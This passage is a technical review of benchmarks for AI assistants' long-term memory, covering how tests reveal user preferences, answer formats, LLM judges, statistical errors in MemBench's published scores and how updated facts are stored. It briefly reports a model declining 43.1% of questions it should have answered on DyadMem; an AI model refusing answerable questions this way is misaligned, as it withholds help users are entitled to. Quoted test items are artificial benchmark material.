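| Inferential | No single remark states it, but a pattern of behaviour points to it. | The user asks which train carriage bans phone calls, when the pool is emptiest and whether a room facing the courtyard is worth the extra money. |

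An explicit statement tests factual memory, and a set of inferential statements tests reflective memory. An incidental statement falls between the two, since the assistant must make a small inference from a single remark.

Feng and colleagues used all three versions for each of 1,000 preferences. They took the incidental version from an existing test, PersonaMem-v2 (described below), and had GPT-5 write the other two. They kept the test questions and the rest of the user's history identical across versions. This is a good design, but the versions differ in more than directness. In the incidental version of their hay fever example, the user wants help with an email that happens to mention sneezing. In the inferential version, the user talks about sneezing and watery eyes on windy days among blossoms, then asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness. This conversation never uses the word "allergy",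 but it is entirely about having one. The inferential version therefore contains more evidence than the incidental one, which may be why most systems recalled more from it.

Less direct statements also make the answer less certain. The user who couldn't hear a word out front may be hard of hearing, and the one who wants a courtyard room may be a light sleeper. Remarks that rule out such explanations make the answer more certain, but they also make the preference more explicit.

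Even a statement that isn't explicit can give the answer away by sharing words with the question. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, from September 2026, uses two cases to argue that text-search systems succeed on explicit preferences because of this overlap. In one case, the user asks for top-rated strategy games. The explicit statement, "I prefer games without historical war settings", shares the word "games" with the request. The implicit statement, that the war settings of the other options don't appeal, shares no useful word with the request. A program that only matches words would find the first statement and miss the second.

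The second case doesn't support the argument as well. The user asks for an indulgent dessert, and the explicit statement is "I'm lactose intolerant and avoid dairy entirely". The two have no words in common, so a system can connect them only by meaning. In the implicit version, however, the user remarks that the salad fits their dietary needs and the other dishes don't, and the correct option is a dairy-free salad. An assistant could choose it by matching the word "salad", without considering dairy. It might also reject the correct option for a good reason, since a salad is a strange answer to a request for an indulgent dessert.

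A tester can measure this kind of leak with a search that matches only words. Feng and colleagues included one, BM25, and had GPT-4o-mini answer from the text it retrieved. When they asked about preferences directly, the model answered 86.7% of questions correctly after explicit statements but only 13.7% after inferential ones. Without any history, it scored below 3%.

The question can also give away the preference. Guo and colleagues describe a user who prefers traditional inns to modern hotels because they feel more authentic. If the user asks for accommodation on a trip meant to immerse them in the local culture, any assistant will suggest a traditional inn, even without knowing the preference. The assistant needs to know it to make the same suggestion when the user just asks where to stay in Japan.

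### PrefEval and PersonaMem-v2

The table compares RealPref (March 2026) with two earlier tests that deal with these problems in different ways. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, February 2025) introduced PrefEval. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a much bigger test in which users mostly imply their preferences.

| Test | Size | How users reveal preferences | Filler |
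|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval (Zhao and colleagues) | 1,000 preferences, each in three forms | In one sentence, by choosing between options, or in passing during a longer chat | Other people's real chatbot conversations, up to 100,000 tokens |
| PersonaMem-v2 (Jiang and colleagues) | 1,000 personas with over 20,000 preferences | Mostly in passing, during everyday tasks such as emails and translations | The user's other conversations, plus coding and maths in the 128,000-token version |
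| RealPref (Guo and colleagues) | 100 users with 1,300 preferences | In four ways, from a direct statement to experiences spread over several sessions | The user's life events, plus impersonal questions, up to about 247,000 tokens |

Zhao and colleagues wrote each PrefEval question so that an ordinary, helpful answer is likely to violate the user's preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. An assistant that forgets preferences will probably suggest a jazz club, so it should score near zero when it writes its own answers. In the multiple-choice version, which has four options, guessing would earn 25%.

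PrefEval's two "implicit" forms are more direct than the name suggests. In one, the assistant lists options and the user accepts or rejects them. Guo and colleagues quote a user who says "The documentaries don't really interest me", and point out that this states a preference plainly. In the other, a longer chat contains one revealing sentence, such as a request for a gluten-free snack because of a severe intolerance. In Feng and colleagues' terms, that sentence is at most incidental.

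RealPref's indirect statements are harder to interpret. A user who prefers dancing to the gym might wonder how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the least direct version, an assistant has to combine several sessions to learn the preference. The user plans to try the gym in one session, reports in a later one that they couldn't stick with it, and eventually mentions that a dance group feels great.

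PrefEval's original results are now mostly of historical interest. Among the 2024 models it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each followed 7% of explicitly stated preferences on restaurant questions with about 3,000 tokens of filler, and o1-preview followed 50%. Adding a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences raised these scores to 45%, 91% and 98%, respectively.

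Small models do badly on PrefEval without special training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemFold*, tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on the form with one revealing sentence. Scores ranged from 2.8% to 19.9% across all methods. In one example, a user who dislikes wearable technology asked how to monitor their fitness, and two of the three methods shown recommended a fitness tracker. But scores from different papers are hard to compare. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.0% in the *MemFold* tests when given the full history, while *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* lists 30.8% for the same model on PrefEval's implicit questions.

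Jiang and colleagues put most of their effort into filtering. GPT-5 generated the PersonaMem-v2 questions and then checked them against four rules:

- A model must not be able to answer without seeing the conversation.
- The correct option must reflect the user's true preference.
- No other option may reflect it.
- The text must not contain stray phrases such as "Sure, here is the answer".

Only about 30% of the questions survived. The third rule would remove many of the problems with MemBench's overlapping tastes, since "Sweet" could hardly appear as a wrong answer for someone who likes sweet and salty food. But it wouldn't remove the *Titanic* question, because "Romance" doesn't reflect the preference in that user's profile, which is "Action". The rules compare the options with the profile. Unlike the Easy Test, they don't check whether a person who reads the statements would arrive at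 the marked answer.

Jiang and colleagues also controlled for stereotypes, because a model might guess a preference from someone's age or nationality without remembering anything they said. They gave each persona some preferences that fit the stereotype and some that went against it. To check these, they showed GPT-5 a preference on its own, asked what sort of person would have it, and compared the guess with the persona. The models they tested averaged 48.9% accuracy on stereotypical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on those that went against the stereotype. A test with only stereotypical preferences would have made these models look much better at remembering people than they are.

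Some conversations contain another person's preferences, for example when the user pastes in someone else's message. Accuracy on these was 17.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The models probably treated the other person's preferences as the user's.

On the multiple-choice questions with 32,000 tokens of history, GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it for correct answers, and it scored 53.8%. A second version, which read the history in eight pieces instead of all at once, scored 55.2%. After each piece, it rewrote a memory of about 2,000 tokens without access to the question, and it then answered from that memory alone.

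Jiang and colleagues trained the small model on 18,000 questions from the same generator that produced the test. The personas were different, but the model could still learn how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference in an email and word a personalised option. These results therefore don't mean that the small model understands people better than GPT-5-Chat does.

*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* reports a higher score, 62.9%, with the same small model, and counts this as a 7.7-point gain over the 2,000-token memory's 55.2%. However, its system wrote free-form answers, while the 55.2% is for multiple choice. The 2,000-token memory system scored 60.7% with free-form answers, so the real gain may be closer to 2 points.

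### Applying a preference to a new situation

In most of these tests, the question concerns the same subject as the statements. For example, the user talks about food and then asks about food. Guo and colleagues also test whether an assistant can apply a preference to a subject the user has never discussed. Each RealPref user has ten original preferences, which appear in the conversations, and three generalised ones, which the assistant has to work out from the original ten.

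Guo and colleagues require a valid generalisation to follow from the same underlying reason as the original preferences and to stay within a neighbouring area of life. If a user wants bullet points in work emails, an assistant may reasonably use a structured outline for a meeting summary, but it shouldn't conclude that the user is impatient and give blunt replies in casual chat.

Their main worked example doesn't follow the second rule very well. A make-up artist prefers street food and fusion cooking to fine dining, boutique hotels to large chains, and unconventional make-up. GPT-4.1 inferred that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films because she values originality. The guess is plausible, but food, hotels and make-up are not obviously close to cinema. Plenty of people seek out unusual restaurants and also enjoy superhero films. In the earlier calculation, each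 of her preferences might be only slightly more common among fans of independent films than among other people. All three may also reflect a single trait, in which case they wouldn't count as independent evidence.

Guo and colleagues checked the generalised preferences by hand. They read the original preferences and the answer options without seeing the intended answer, and kept the cases in which they could pick the right option. This confirms that people can guess the generalisations GPT-4.1 made. Because the users are invented, it can't show whether real people with these tastes avoid blockbusters.

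The models did worse on generalised preferences than on original ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored their written answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, agreement with it, and general usefulness. When reminded to consider the user's preferences, the Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on generalised preferences than they had on original ones without the reminder. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved with the reminder, but still scored lower than they had on original preferences without it.

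Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of initiative, but some could equally reflect sensible caution, which the scoring discourages. If the make-up artist asks for a film and the assistant only asks what she usually enjoys, it gets 2 out of 5 for usefulness. If it suggests a varied list without mentioning her love of originality, it gets 1 out of 5 for awareness, even if she would have liked any film on it.

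## Asking the questions and reading the scores

After choosing a preference and writing the remarks that reveal it, a tester still has to word a question and decide which answers are right. The wording and the marking can change the same system's score by more than ten points.

### Picking an answer or writing one

Every MemBench question is multiple choice. Tan and colleagues chose this format because an assistant can word a correct answer in many ways, and a grader may mark some of them wrong. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

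The options can also give away the answer. One factual question asks for the name of the company where the user's subordinate works. The options, which Qin and colleagues reprint, are "Innovative Tech Engineering Solutions", "Innovative Engineering Solutions", "Tech Engineering Innovations" and "Creative Tech Solutions". The first is correct, and someone who had never seen the conversation might well pick it because the other three look like altered copies of it.

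A reflective question in the same paper has a different fault. The user praises hot mulled wine, spicy chai latte and warm cinnamon rolls, and the options are "Bitter", "Sweet and Spicy", "Warm and Spicy" and "Sweet". The marked answer is "Warm and Spicy", but "Sweet and Spicy" is about as good an inference because chai lattes and cinnamon rolls are usually sweet. An assistant can still choose the marked answer by copying from the user's first message, which praises the wine's "warm, spiced flavor".

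If the assistant has to write its own answer, there are no options to exploit and guessing earns very little. Lin and colleagues used both formats in RefMem-Bench, their test of reflective memory, along with a third in which the model must pick every correct option. These are the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, with no added memory system:

| Format | Score | Guessing | Score corrected for guessing |
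|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of four options | 45.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Pick all the correct options out of four | 33.2% | about 7% | 28% |
| Write a short answer | 21.1% | near 0% | 21% |

The last column is (score − chance) / (1 − chance). It estimates the share of questions the model could answer, assuming it guessed at random on the rest. The second format has 15 possible sets of options, so a random choice is right about 7% of the time. The correction removes most of the difference in raw scores that makes writing an answer look twice as hard as picking one. The comparison is rough because each format has its own questions.

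A model that writes its own answers can also decline to give one, so a low overall score can reflect excessive caution rather than poor memory. In *DyadMem* (2026), an October test with 5,935 questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 36.8% overall, behind the smaller and older Qwen3-4B at 43.4%. But Qwen3.5-9B declined 43.1% of the time when it should have answered. On the questions that each model did answer, Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.9% and Qwen3-4B scored 52.0%.

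A multiple-choice test can allow for this with an extra option. *MEMORA* (2026) describes a test of what a system remembers about people's preferences and habits from videos of them cooking. Every question includes "information not available" as option E, and for some questions E is correct because the evidence concerns a different person. MemBench has no such option in the examples above, so an assistant that has forgotten the dishes has to guess, and a quarter of its guesses will be scored as correct recall.

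### Marking written answers

Comparing a written answer with the answer key character by character is the simplest way to mark it, but this would fail an assistant that gave Amelia Brooks's birthday as "December 11th" when the key has "12/11".

Counting shared words gives partial credit, but it can score a wrong answer above a right one. A common measure, F1, combines two fractions: the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, and the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. If the key is "Sweet and Salty", the wrong answer "Sweet and Sour" shares two words out of three and scores 0.67, while the right answer "sugary things with some salt" shares none and scores 0.

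Most researchers therefore use a second language model to judge whether the assistant's answer means the same as the reference answer. Lin and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 240 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 238, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B agreed on 224.

Judges agree with people less often when they can award partial credit. In *A-TMA* (2026), a person checked 100 verdicts by Llama 3.3 70B. The person and the model agreed on 93 when they judged only whether the answer was acceptable, but on 80 when they also had to separate correct answers from partially correct ones. *EvalMem* (2026) reports 96.7% agreement between GPT-5-mini and people on right-or-wrong verdicts. Some of the disagreements were over long answers that contained the correct value along with out-of-date details, which matters when testing whether an assistant has replaced an old fact.

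A judge's mistakes may also favour the system under test. *MemLens* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, used fixed rules to re-mark 12,234 answers that had definite keys. In 5.4% of cases the judge had accepted an answer that the rules marked wrong, and in 1.0% it had rejected one that the rules marked right, so it raised the average score by about four points.

Different judges can disagree by much more than that. On *DyadMem*, the same answers from GPT-5.6-Sol scored 70.3% with GPT-5-mini as judge, 57.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model still ranked third or fourth out of 20 with each judge. A tester can therefore compare systems marked by the same judge with some confidence, but a score of 70% in one paper and 57% in another may come from equally good systems.

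The answer key may be wrong. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts checked every verdict on two benchmarks and found 19 LoCoMo questions whose official answers had the wrong person, the wrong date or an unsupported claim about time.

The way developers average the marked answers can change which system ranks first. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) traces two widely quoted results on LongMemEval, which has 500 questions. The advertised scores are 95.4% for OMEGA and 94.87% for Mastra OM, but OMEGA answered 466 questions correctly and Mastra OM answered 468. Both developers averaged the scores for each question type, so an answer in a small category counted for more than one in a large category. OMEGA's developer also used a different judge from the benchmark's usual one.

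### How much the question gives away

MemBench's flavour question begins "According to the dishes I mentioned", and its film question begins similarly. These openings specify what kind of message is relevant. A search for "dishes I mentioned" and "flavor" will probably find messages about dishes, so the system doesn't have to work out that the user's food remarks are relevant.

A question without this cue might be "Which ice cream should I order?", with salted caramel, lemon, chilli chocolate and plain vanilla as options. The system has to connect ice cream with earlier remarks about prosciutto and peanut butter cookies. *T-Mem* (2026) reports results on LoCoMo-Plus, an extension of LoCoMo that goes further. Its questions share no telling words with the evidence and are connected to it only by the story or a chain of cause and effect. The allergy and macaron test described earlier showed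 how much a lack of shared words can matter for stated facts.

A direct question tests whether the system holds the information at all, while an indirect one tests whether it would help in ordinary use. MemBench uses only direct questions, so its scores for reflective memory are likely to be higher than a user's experience would suggest.

Every test also needs a run without any history, like RealPref's Blind Test, to measure how well a model can score by guessing. *Ground Truth First* (2026) includes such a run and adds the opposite check. Before testing any memory system, the researchers gave a model the complete history and asked it every question. It answered 215 of 220 correctly, and they dropped the other five. The two runs give a floor and a ceiling for the scores. Tan and colleagues published neither for MemBench, although their full-history baseline comes close to a ceiling when the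 history is short.

### What MemBench measured

Tan and colleagues published their results in July 2025. They compared seven memory designs, all using Qwen2.5-7B:

- Full history gives the model as much of the conversation as fits.
- Recent messages does the same with a smaller window.
- Plain retrieval searches for messages similar to the question.
- Generative Agents writes reflections, as described earlier.
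- MemoryBank writes daily summaries and gradually forgets old material.
- MemGPT moves text between a small working memory and a larger archive.
- Self-Controlled Memory (SCM) decides for itself which memories to use.

The full dataset has about 53,000 questions. Running slow memory systems on all of them would take a very long time, so the published results come from samples of 820 questions with short histories and 219 with long ones. Each table cell gives the score on short histories, then the score on long ones. Random guessing would score 0.25.

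| Design | Facts, participation | Facts, observation | Preferences, participation | Preferences, observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.647 → 0.489 | 0.786 → 0.631 | 0.733 → 0.533 | 0.883 → 0.333 |
| Recent messages | 0.639 → 0.422 | 0.800 → 0.512 | 0.700 → 0.333 | 0.867 → 0.400 |
| Plain retrieval | (0.692 → 0.833) | (0.883 → 0.933) | 0.692 → 0.833 | 0.883 → 0.933 |
| Generative Agents | 0.478 → 0.455 | 0.779 → 0.476 | 0.742 → 0.333 | 0.883 → 0.200 |
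| MemoryBank | 0.442 → 0.456 | 0.721 → 0.488 | 0.692 → 0.400 | 0.900 → 0.333 |
| MemGPT | 0.455 → 0.411 | 0.789 → 0.488 | 0.733 → 0.367 | 0.883 → 0.200 |
| SCM | 0.355 → 0.444 | 0.529 → 0.429 | 0.542 → 0.267 | 0.783 → 0.333 |
| *Number of questions* | 360 → 90 | 280 → 84 | 120 → 30 | 60 → 15 |

The scores in brackets are almost certainly a mistake, for reasons given below.

Tan and colleagues also measured how long each design takes to read from memory and write to it. MemoryBank was the slowest to write, at 8 to 18 seconds per message. MemGPT took 4.5 seconds to read on the factual participation questions. Full history took about a thousandth of a second for either, but this figure is misleading because it covers only fetching the text. The model still has to process all of that text before answering, which was the slow part in the *Mem0* tests. A fair comparison would measure the time from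 the user's question to the answer.

For plain retrieval they also measured recall, the share of the evidence messages that appear among the ten the search returns. They could do this because the generator had marked the evidence when it wrote the conversations. On factual questions with long histories, recall was 0.749 in participation and 0.769 in observation. They give no recall for reflective questions. Lin and colleagues measure it more loosely for those questions, by averaging how close in meaning the returned text is to the real evidence. This gives some credit for messages that only resemble the evidence, and it leaves out questions for which the system returned nothing.

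### Why preferences scored higher than facts

On short histories, every design except plain retrieval scored higher on preferences than on facts in both settings. Generative Agents, for example, scored 0.742 on preferences and 0.478 on facts in the participation setting. This is surprising if reflective memory is the higher and harder level.

The scores for each question type explain much of it. These are for short histories:

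| Question type | Participation: full history | Participation: retrieval | Observation: full history | Observation: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Joining facts | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Comparing two people or things | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Counting | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| Post-processing | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.820 | 0.780 |
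| Updated facts | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| Assistant's own words, one session | 0.700 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Assistant's own words, several sessions | 0.550 | 0.300 | – | – |
| Preference | 0.733 | 0.692 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Emotion | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.630 | 0.593 |

Recalling a single fact was easier than inferring a preference. The factual average is lower because it also includes counting, comparing and remembering what the assistant said.

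Counting questions were the hardest. Participation scores ranged from 0.225 to 0.45 across the seven designs, consistent with a sample of 40 questions. Full history got 11 right, when guessing would get about 10. Forgetting can't be the main reason, because a conversation of about 10,000 tokens should leave every relative's home town visible to the model. The model apparently had the facts but couldn't count them. The recent-messages design did best, with 18 right, although it gave the model no information that full history lacked. The shorter input may have helped, or the result may have been luck.

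The scores on the comparing questions are also less impressive than they look. If the question is whether Clara Jennings or Landon Pierce is older, a guesser can ignore any option that names neither of them and be right half the time, so a score of 0.55 is barely better than tossing a coin. SCM got 0.05, far below what any kind of guessing would get, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

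The preference questions may also have had less text to search. In the full dataset, participation conversations for these reflective questions average 2,195 tokens, about a fifth of the 10,285 for factual ones. Tan and colleagues label the short test set "0-10k" in their published files, so the sample probably kept some of this difference.

Changing the model also affected factual scores more than preference scores. With full history in participation, factual scores ranged from 0.475 for GLM-4-9B to 0.736 for GPT-4o-mini, while preference scores for the same models ranged only from 0.658 to 0.783. The preference questions may not require much inference, since weak and strong models answered them about equally well.

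### Why retrieval held up on long histories

With long histories, plain retrieval kept its preference scores, while the scores of every other design fell. The full-history score dropped from 0.733 to 0.533 in participation and from 0.883 to 0.333 in observation. Tan and colleagues suggest that the evidence was outside the model's limited context window. Generative Agents and MemGPT dropped to 0.200 in observation, no better than guessing.

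A preference question is unusually forgiving of an incomplete search. Take the numbers from the previous section, in which people with the right taste mention a suitable dish with probability 0.6 and others do so with probability 0.2. With four equally likely options, the probability of the right one is

0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 3 × 0.2ⁿ)

after *n* dishes. That is 0.50 after one dish, 0.75 after two and 0.90 after three. A system that finds three of the five dishes can usually answer correctly, and it doesn't matter which three.

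Suppose the search finds each evidence message independently with probability 0.75, which is close to the measured recall for facts. It will find at least three of five dishes about 90% of the time. Counting the people in Philadelphia requires both relevant messages, and the search will find both 56% of the time. Being certain that nobody else lives there requires all eight messages about home towns, and the search will find all eight only 10% of the time.

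The news filler also helped, because it is easy to tell apart from remarks about dishes. These results show that search can find a few remarks about food in a large amount of news. The reader model still did the inferring, so the results don't show that retrieval is good at inference.

### Checking the published scores

The long preference sets are very small, with 30 questions in participation and 15 in observation. Retrieval's score of 0.933 is 14 right answers out of 15, and full history's 0.333 is 5. Scores from so few questions are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals here show the range of true scores reasonably compatible with each result. They use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

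| Long histories, preferences | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, participation | 25 of 30 | 0.833 | 0.66 to 0.93 |
| Full history, participation | 16 of 30 | 0.533 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Retrieval, observation | 14 of 15 | 0.933 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Full history, observation | 5 of 15 | 0.333 | 0.15 to 0.58 |

The samples are still large enough to show that retrieval did better. If the two designs were equally good, a gap this big would turn up by chance about once in 40 tests for participation and once in 600 for observation (by Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as separate samples). The samples are too small to show how much better retrieval did, and its true advantage in participation could be anywhere from a few points to more than 50.

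Small samples also explain why retrieval's preference scores went up when the histories got longer, from 0.692 to 0.833 and from 0.883 to 0.933. Adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant news can't have made the search easier. The short and long sets contain different numbers of questions, and the interval for 0.692 (0.60 to 0.77) overlaps the one for 0.833.

For comparison, *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tests a memory system on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 91.4%, 7.6 points more than the best competitor (95% interval for the difference, 5.8 to 9.3 points). In their published files, Tan and colleagues advise anyone testing long contexts to sample more examples.

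The second problem is that the headline reflective scores leave out emotion. MemBench has reflective questions about preferences and about emotions, and emotion scores were lower in every case. For all seven designs in both settings, the published reflective score is the preference score. In participation, for example, full history scored 0.733 on preferences and 0.593 on emotions, and its published reflective score is 0.733. If the two kinds of question counted equally, full history would score 0.663 in participation, still slightly above its 0.647 on facts. In observation it would score 0.757, below its 0.786 on facts. The finding that reflective scores match or exceed factual ones is therefore based on preference questions alone.

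The designs probably didn't all answer the same emotion questions. In participation, MemoryBank scored 0.296 and SCM 0.294. If they had answered the same set, their scores would differ by at least one correct answer, and the set would need more than 330 questions for one answer to make so small a difference. The scores fit much smaller samples, of about 27 questions for MemoryBank and 17 or 34 for SCM.

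A more serious error affects plain retrieval's factual scores. All four (0.692, 0.833, 0.883 and 0.933) are identical to its preference scores, and two are impossible given the number of factual questions. With 84 questions, 78 right answers would give 0.929 and 79 would give 0.940, so no result rounds to 0.933. With 280 questions, no result rounds to 0.883. Both scores are possible with the 15 and 60 preference questions, so somebody probably copied the preference row into the factual table.

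The scores by question type support this. Retrieval's eight factual scores in participation average about 0.54, but the published figure is 0.692. For each of the other six designs, the same average is within 0.02 of the published figure. Retrieval's true factual score on short participation histories is therefore probably about 0.54, below full history's 0.647. Its factual scores on long histories are unknown. Recall of about 0.75 suggests that it still found most of the evidence, but Tan and colleagues' data don't support the claim that it answered 83% or 93% of factual questions.

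The length of the long observation histories is also unclear. It is about 10,000 tokens each in the text but 100k in the column headings of the results. The larger number seems more likely, because full history did reasonably well on participation conversations of about 10,000 tokens, and a fall to 0.333 at the same length would be hard to explain. If the text is right, though, full history failed on a conversation that would fit several times over in many models' context windows.

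The text and the table also differ on speed. In the text, Generative Agents took much longer with GPT-4o-mini than with other models. In the table, writing a message took about 1 second with GPT-4o-mini and 6 seconds with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini was slower only for reading in participation, at 0.107 seconds instead of 0.045.

These errors can spread into later work. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested their own assistant, ProAct, on MemBench's reflective participation questions with the same Qwen2.5-7B model. They report 0.843 on short histories and 0.863 on long ones, against 0.742 and 0.833 for the best earlier designs. But they describe their score as covering both preferences and emotions, while the earlier scores cover preferences alone. The samples also seem to differ, because 0.863 isn't a possible score on 30 questions. On long histories, the lead of 0.03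 would be less than one question out of 30. ProAct may well be better than its scores indicate, since emotions are harder, but a proper comparison would run every design on the same questions.

### Running MemBench again in 2026

Qin and colleagues ran a larger test with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They used 374 factual and 194 reflective questions, including some about emotions, and compared their Bayes-factor method with several memory systems. For the two rows near the bottom of the table, they varied only how they chose the messages for the untrained reader.

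| What the model received | Factual | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| All the user's messages | 64.2% | 56.7% |
| RMM, which summarises the history at several levels of detail | 36.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.5% | 61.3% |
| A-MEM, which extracts and organises facts | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| MemoryBank | 51.5% | 69.6% |
| Messages similar to the question | 59.6% | 59.3% |
| Messages ranked by how predictable their wording is | 25.7% | 57.2% |
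| *Guessing* | 25% | 25% |

With full history, the 95% intervals are 59% to 69% for facts and 50% to 63% for reflective questions. Facts now seem easier than reflection, the reverse of the 2025 result. We can't use the 2025 and 2026 scores to judge progress between the two models, including at inferring preferences, because Qin and colleagues drew different samples, included emotions, and removed the assistant's messages along with the questions that depended on them. They also discarded questions for which their scoring model found no useful message.

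Comparisons within the table are safer. All four memory systems did worse than full history on facts, but three of the four did better on reflective questions. MemoryBank got about 135 reflective questions right, compared with 110 for full history. A plausible explanation is that summarising a conversation loses names and numbers but keeps the general impression of what someone likes, and may even make it easier to see. The pattern depends partly on the reader model. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four systems beat full history on reflective questions, and A-MEM and MemoryBank also beat it slightly on facts. Some runs may also be missing a few questions, because A-MEM's 64.89% isn't a possible score on 194 questions. On that total, 125 right answers would give 64.43% and 126 would give 64.95%.

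Ranking messages by how predictable their wording is seems not to use the question at all. This method scored 25.7% on factual questions, the same as guessing, but 57.2% on reflective questions, slightly more than reading everything the user had said. Choosing messages by their similarity to the question scored only two points higher on reflective questions.

One explanation is that almost any message reveals the preference. The mulled wine conversation has 11 user messages, and nearly all of them are about warm, spiced food and drink, so five picked at random would still reveal the taste. By contrast, the conversation that mentions the subordinate's company has at least 156 user messages, and only one says where the subordinate works, so five random picks would include it about 3% of the time. The other explanation is that the options themselves reveal the answer, as some did in RealPref.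 Running the model with no history would show which is right, since a score still well above 25% would have to come from the options. Either way, many of these reflective questions test neither search nor the ability to connect scattered remarks.

Qin and colleagues' system learned to answer counting questions after they trained its reader and message selector. On the counting and comparing questions they selected, it beat the better of Mem0 and RMM by 48 to 77 points, though the competing systems had no such training. Overall, it scored 88.8% on factual questions and 77.3% on reflective ones.

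All these MemBench scores come from small models. Larger and newer models do much better on similar questions when the history fits in their context window. *PERMA* (March 2026) tests preferences using histories of about 35,600 tokens. Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 93.0% on its multiple-choice questions when given the full history. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.0% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.6%.

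With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, plain retrieval scored 66.9%, Mem0 66.2% and MemOS 75.2%. Replacing the model made far more difference than replacing the memory system. But retrieval cut the text to about 865 tokens, a fortieth of the full history, with a loss of five points. Its searches took 17 milliseconds, compared with 556 for Mem0.

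## Testing whether a corrected fact replaces the old one

In MemBench's example of an update, the user says an event called the Policing Forum lasts four days, then writes "I just realized I need to correct myself" and says it lasts only one. Tan and colleagues ask how long the forum lasts, and the correct answer is one day.

An assistant could pass this test without updating anything, for example if it had lost the first message. It could also pass after deleting everything else it knew about the forum. A full test would therefore ask several questions. *MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026) uses another example, in which a user lives in Delhi and later moves to Mumbai.

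| What to check | The forum | The move |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | How long does the forum last? | Where do I live? |
| Former value | How long did I first say it lasts? | Where did I live before? |
| Time of the change | When did I correct myself? | When did I move? |
| Unrelated facts | Where is the forum? | What is my job? |

The questions about the former value differ because the user did once live in Delhi, but the forum never lasted four days. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) borrows a solution from database design and keeps one date for when a fact is true and another for when the system recorded it. If a user writes on June 10 that they moved in April, a store that keeps only message dates will date the move to June.

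### Overwriting, dating or keeping both

Suppose the user writes "I live in Delhi" on March 3, "I moved to Mumbai in April" on June 10, and "I stay in Delhi when visiting family" on July 20. Dutta and colleagues use the last message as an example of a remark that sounds like a change of address but isn't one.

| Method | What the system stores | Question it is likely to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | Lives in Mumbai | Where did I live before? |
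| Append with dates | All three messages and their dates | Where do I live? (if the newest mention of a city wins) |
| Mark as superseded | Mumbai is current; Delhi ended in April | Where did I live before? (if the search skips ended facts) |
| Leave both | Lives in Delhi; lives in Mumbai | Where do I live? |

Overwriting an old fact keeps the memory store small but loses information about the user's past. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (Kang, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a system that replaces "I am traveling in Europe" with "I am back in Korea" and so loses the record of the trip. Some systems delete both statements when a situation ends. After "I have COVID" and "I am completely cured of COVID", such a system has no record that the user was ill.

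Appending keeps all the information, but the search has to find the June message and the reader model has to compare the dates. A rule that the newest statement wins would record the user as living in Delhi again in July.

Marking Delhi as superseded keeps the old value without treating it as current, but the system still has to decide whether to show it to the model that answers. *Ground Truth First* compared dated links between versions of a fact with a history written in prose. The model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 with the links and 79 with the prose, because the links showed it old values. "Moved from Delhi to Mumbai in April" may be easier to read correctly than two database entries.

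Kang and colleagues also favour rewriting. Their system would turn the two travel messages into "I traveled to Europe". They compared rewriting with replacing and deleting, using 50 memories from Korean conversations, and human evaluators preferred the rewritten version 76% of the time. Simply accumulating summaries produced the most contradictions. But a rewritten sentence can lose details too, and "I traveled to Europe" leaves out when the trip happened.

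A system can also wait until the user asks a question to decide whether a newer fact replaces an older one. *MoM* (2026) describes a search for pairs of similar messages with different dates. A model judges whether the two messages give different values for what the question asks about, and if so, the system drops the earlier one. The model never has to work out which is newer. This suits "Where do I live?", but it could discard the answer to "Where did I live before?"

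### What MemBench's scores suggest

In 2025, Tan and colleagues tested how seven memory designs, all using Qwen2.5-7B, handled updates on short histories. Random guessing would give a score of 0.25.

| Design | One fact, participation | Update, participation | One fact, observation | Update, observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.825 | 0.750 | 0.920 | 0.600 |
| Recent messages | 0.850 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.650 |
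| Plain retrieval | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.920 | 0.450 |
| Generative Agents | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.880 | 0.400 |
| MemoryBank | 0.575 | 0.550 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
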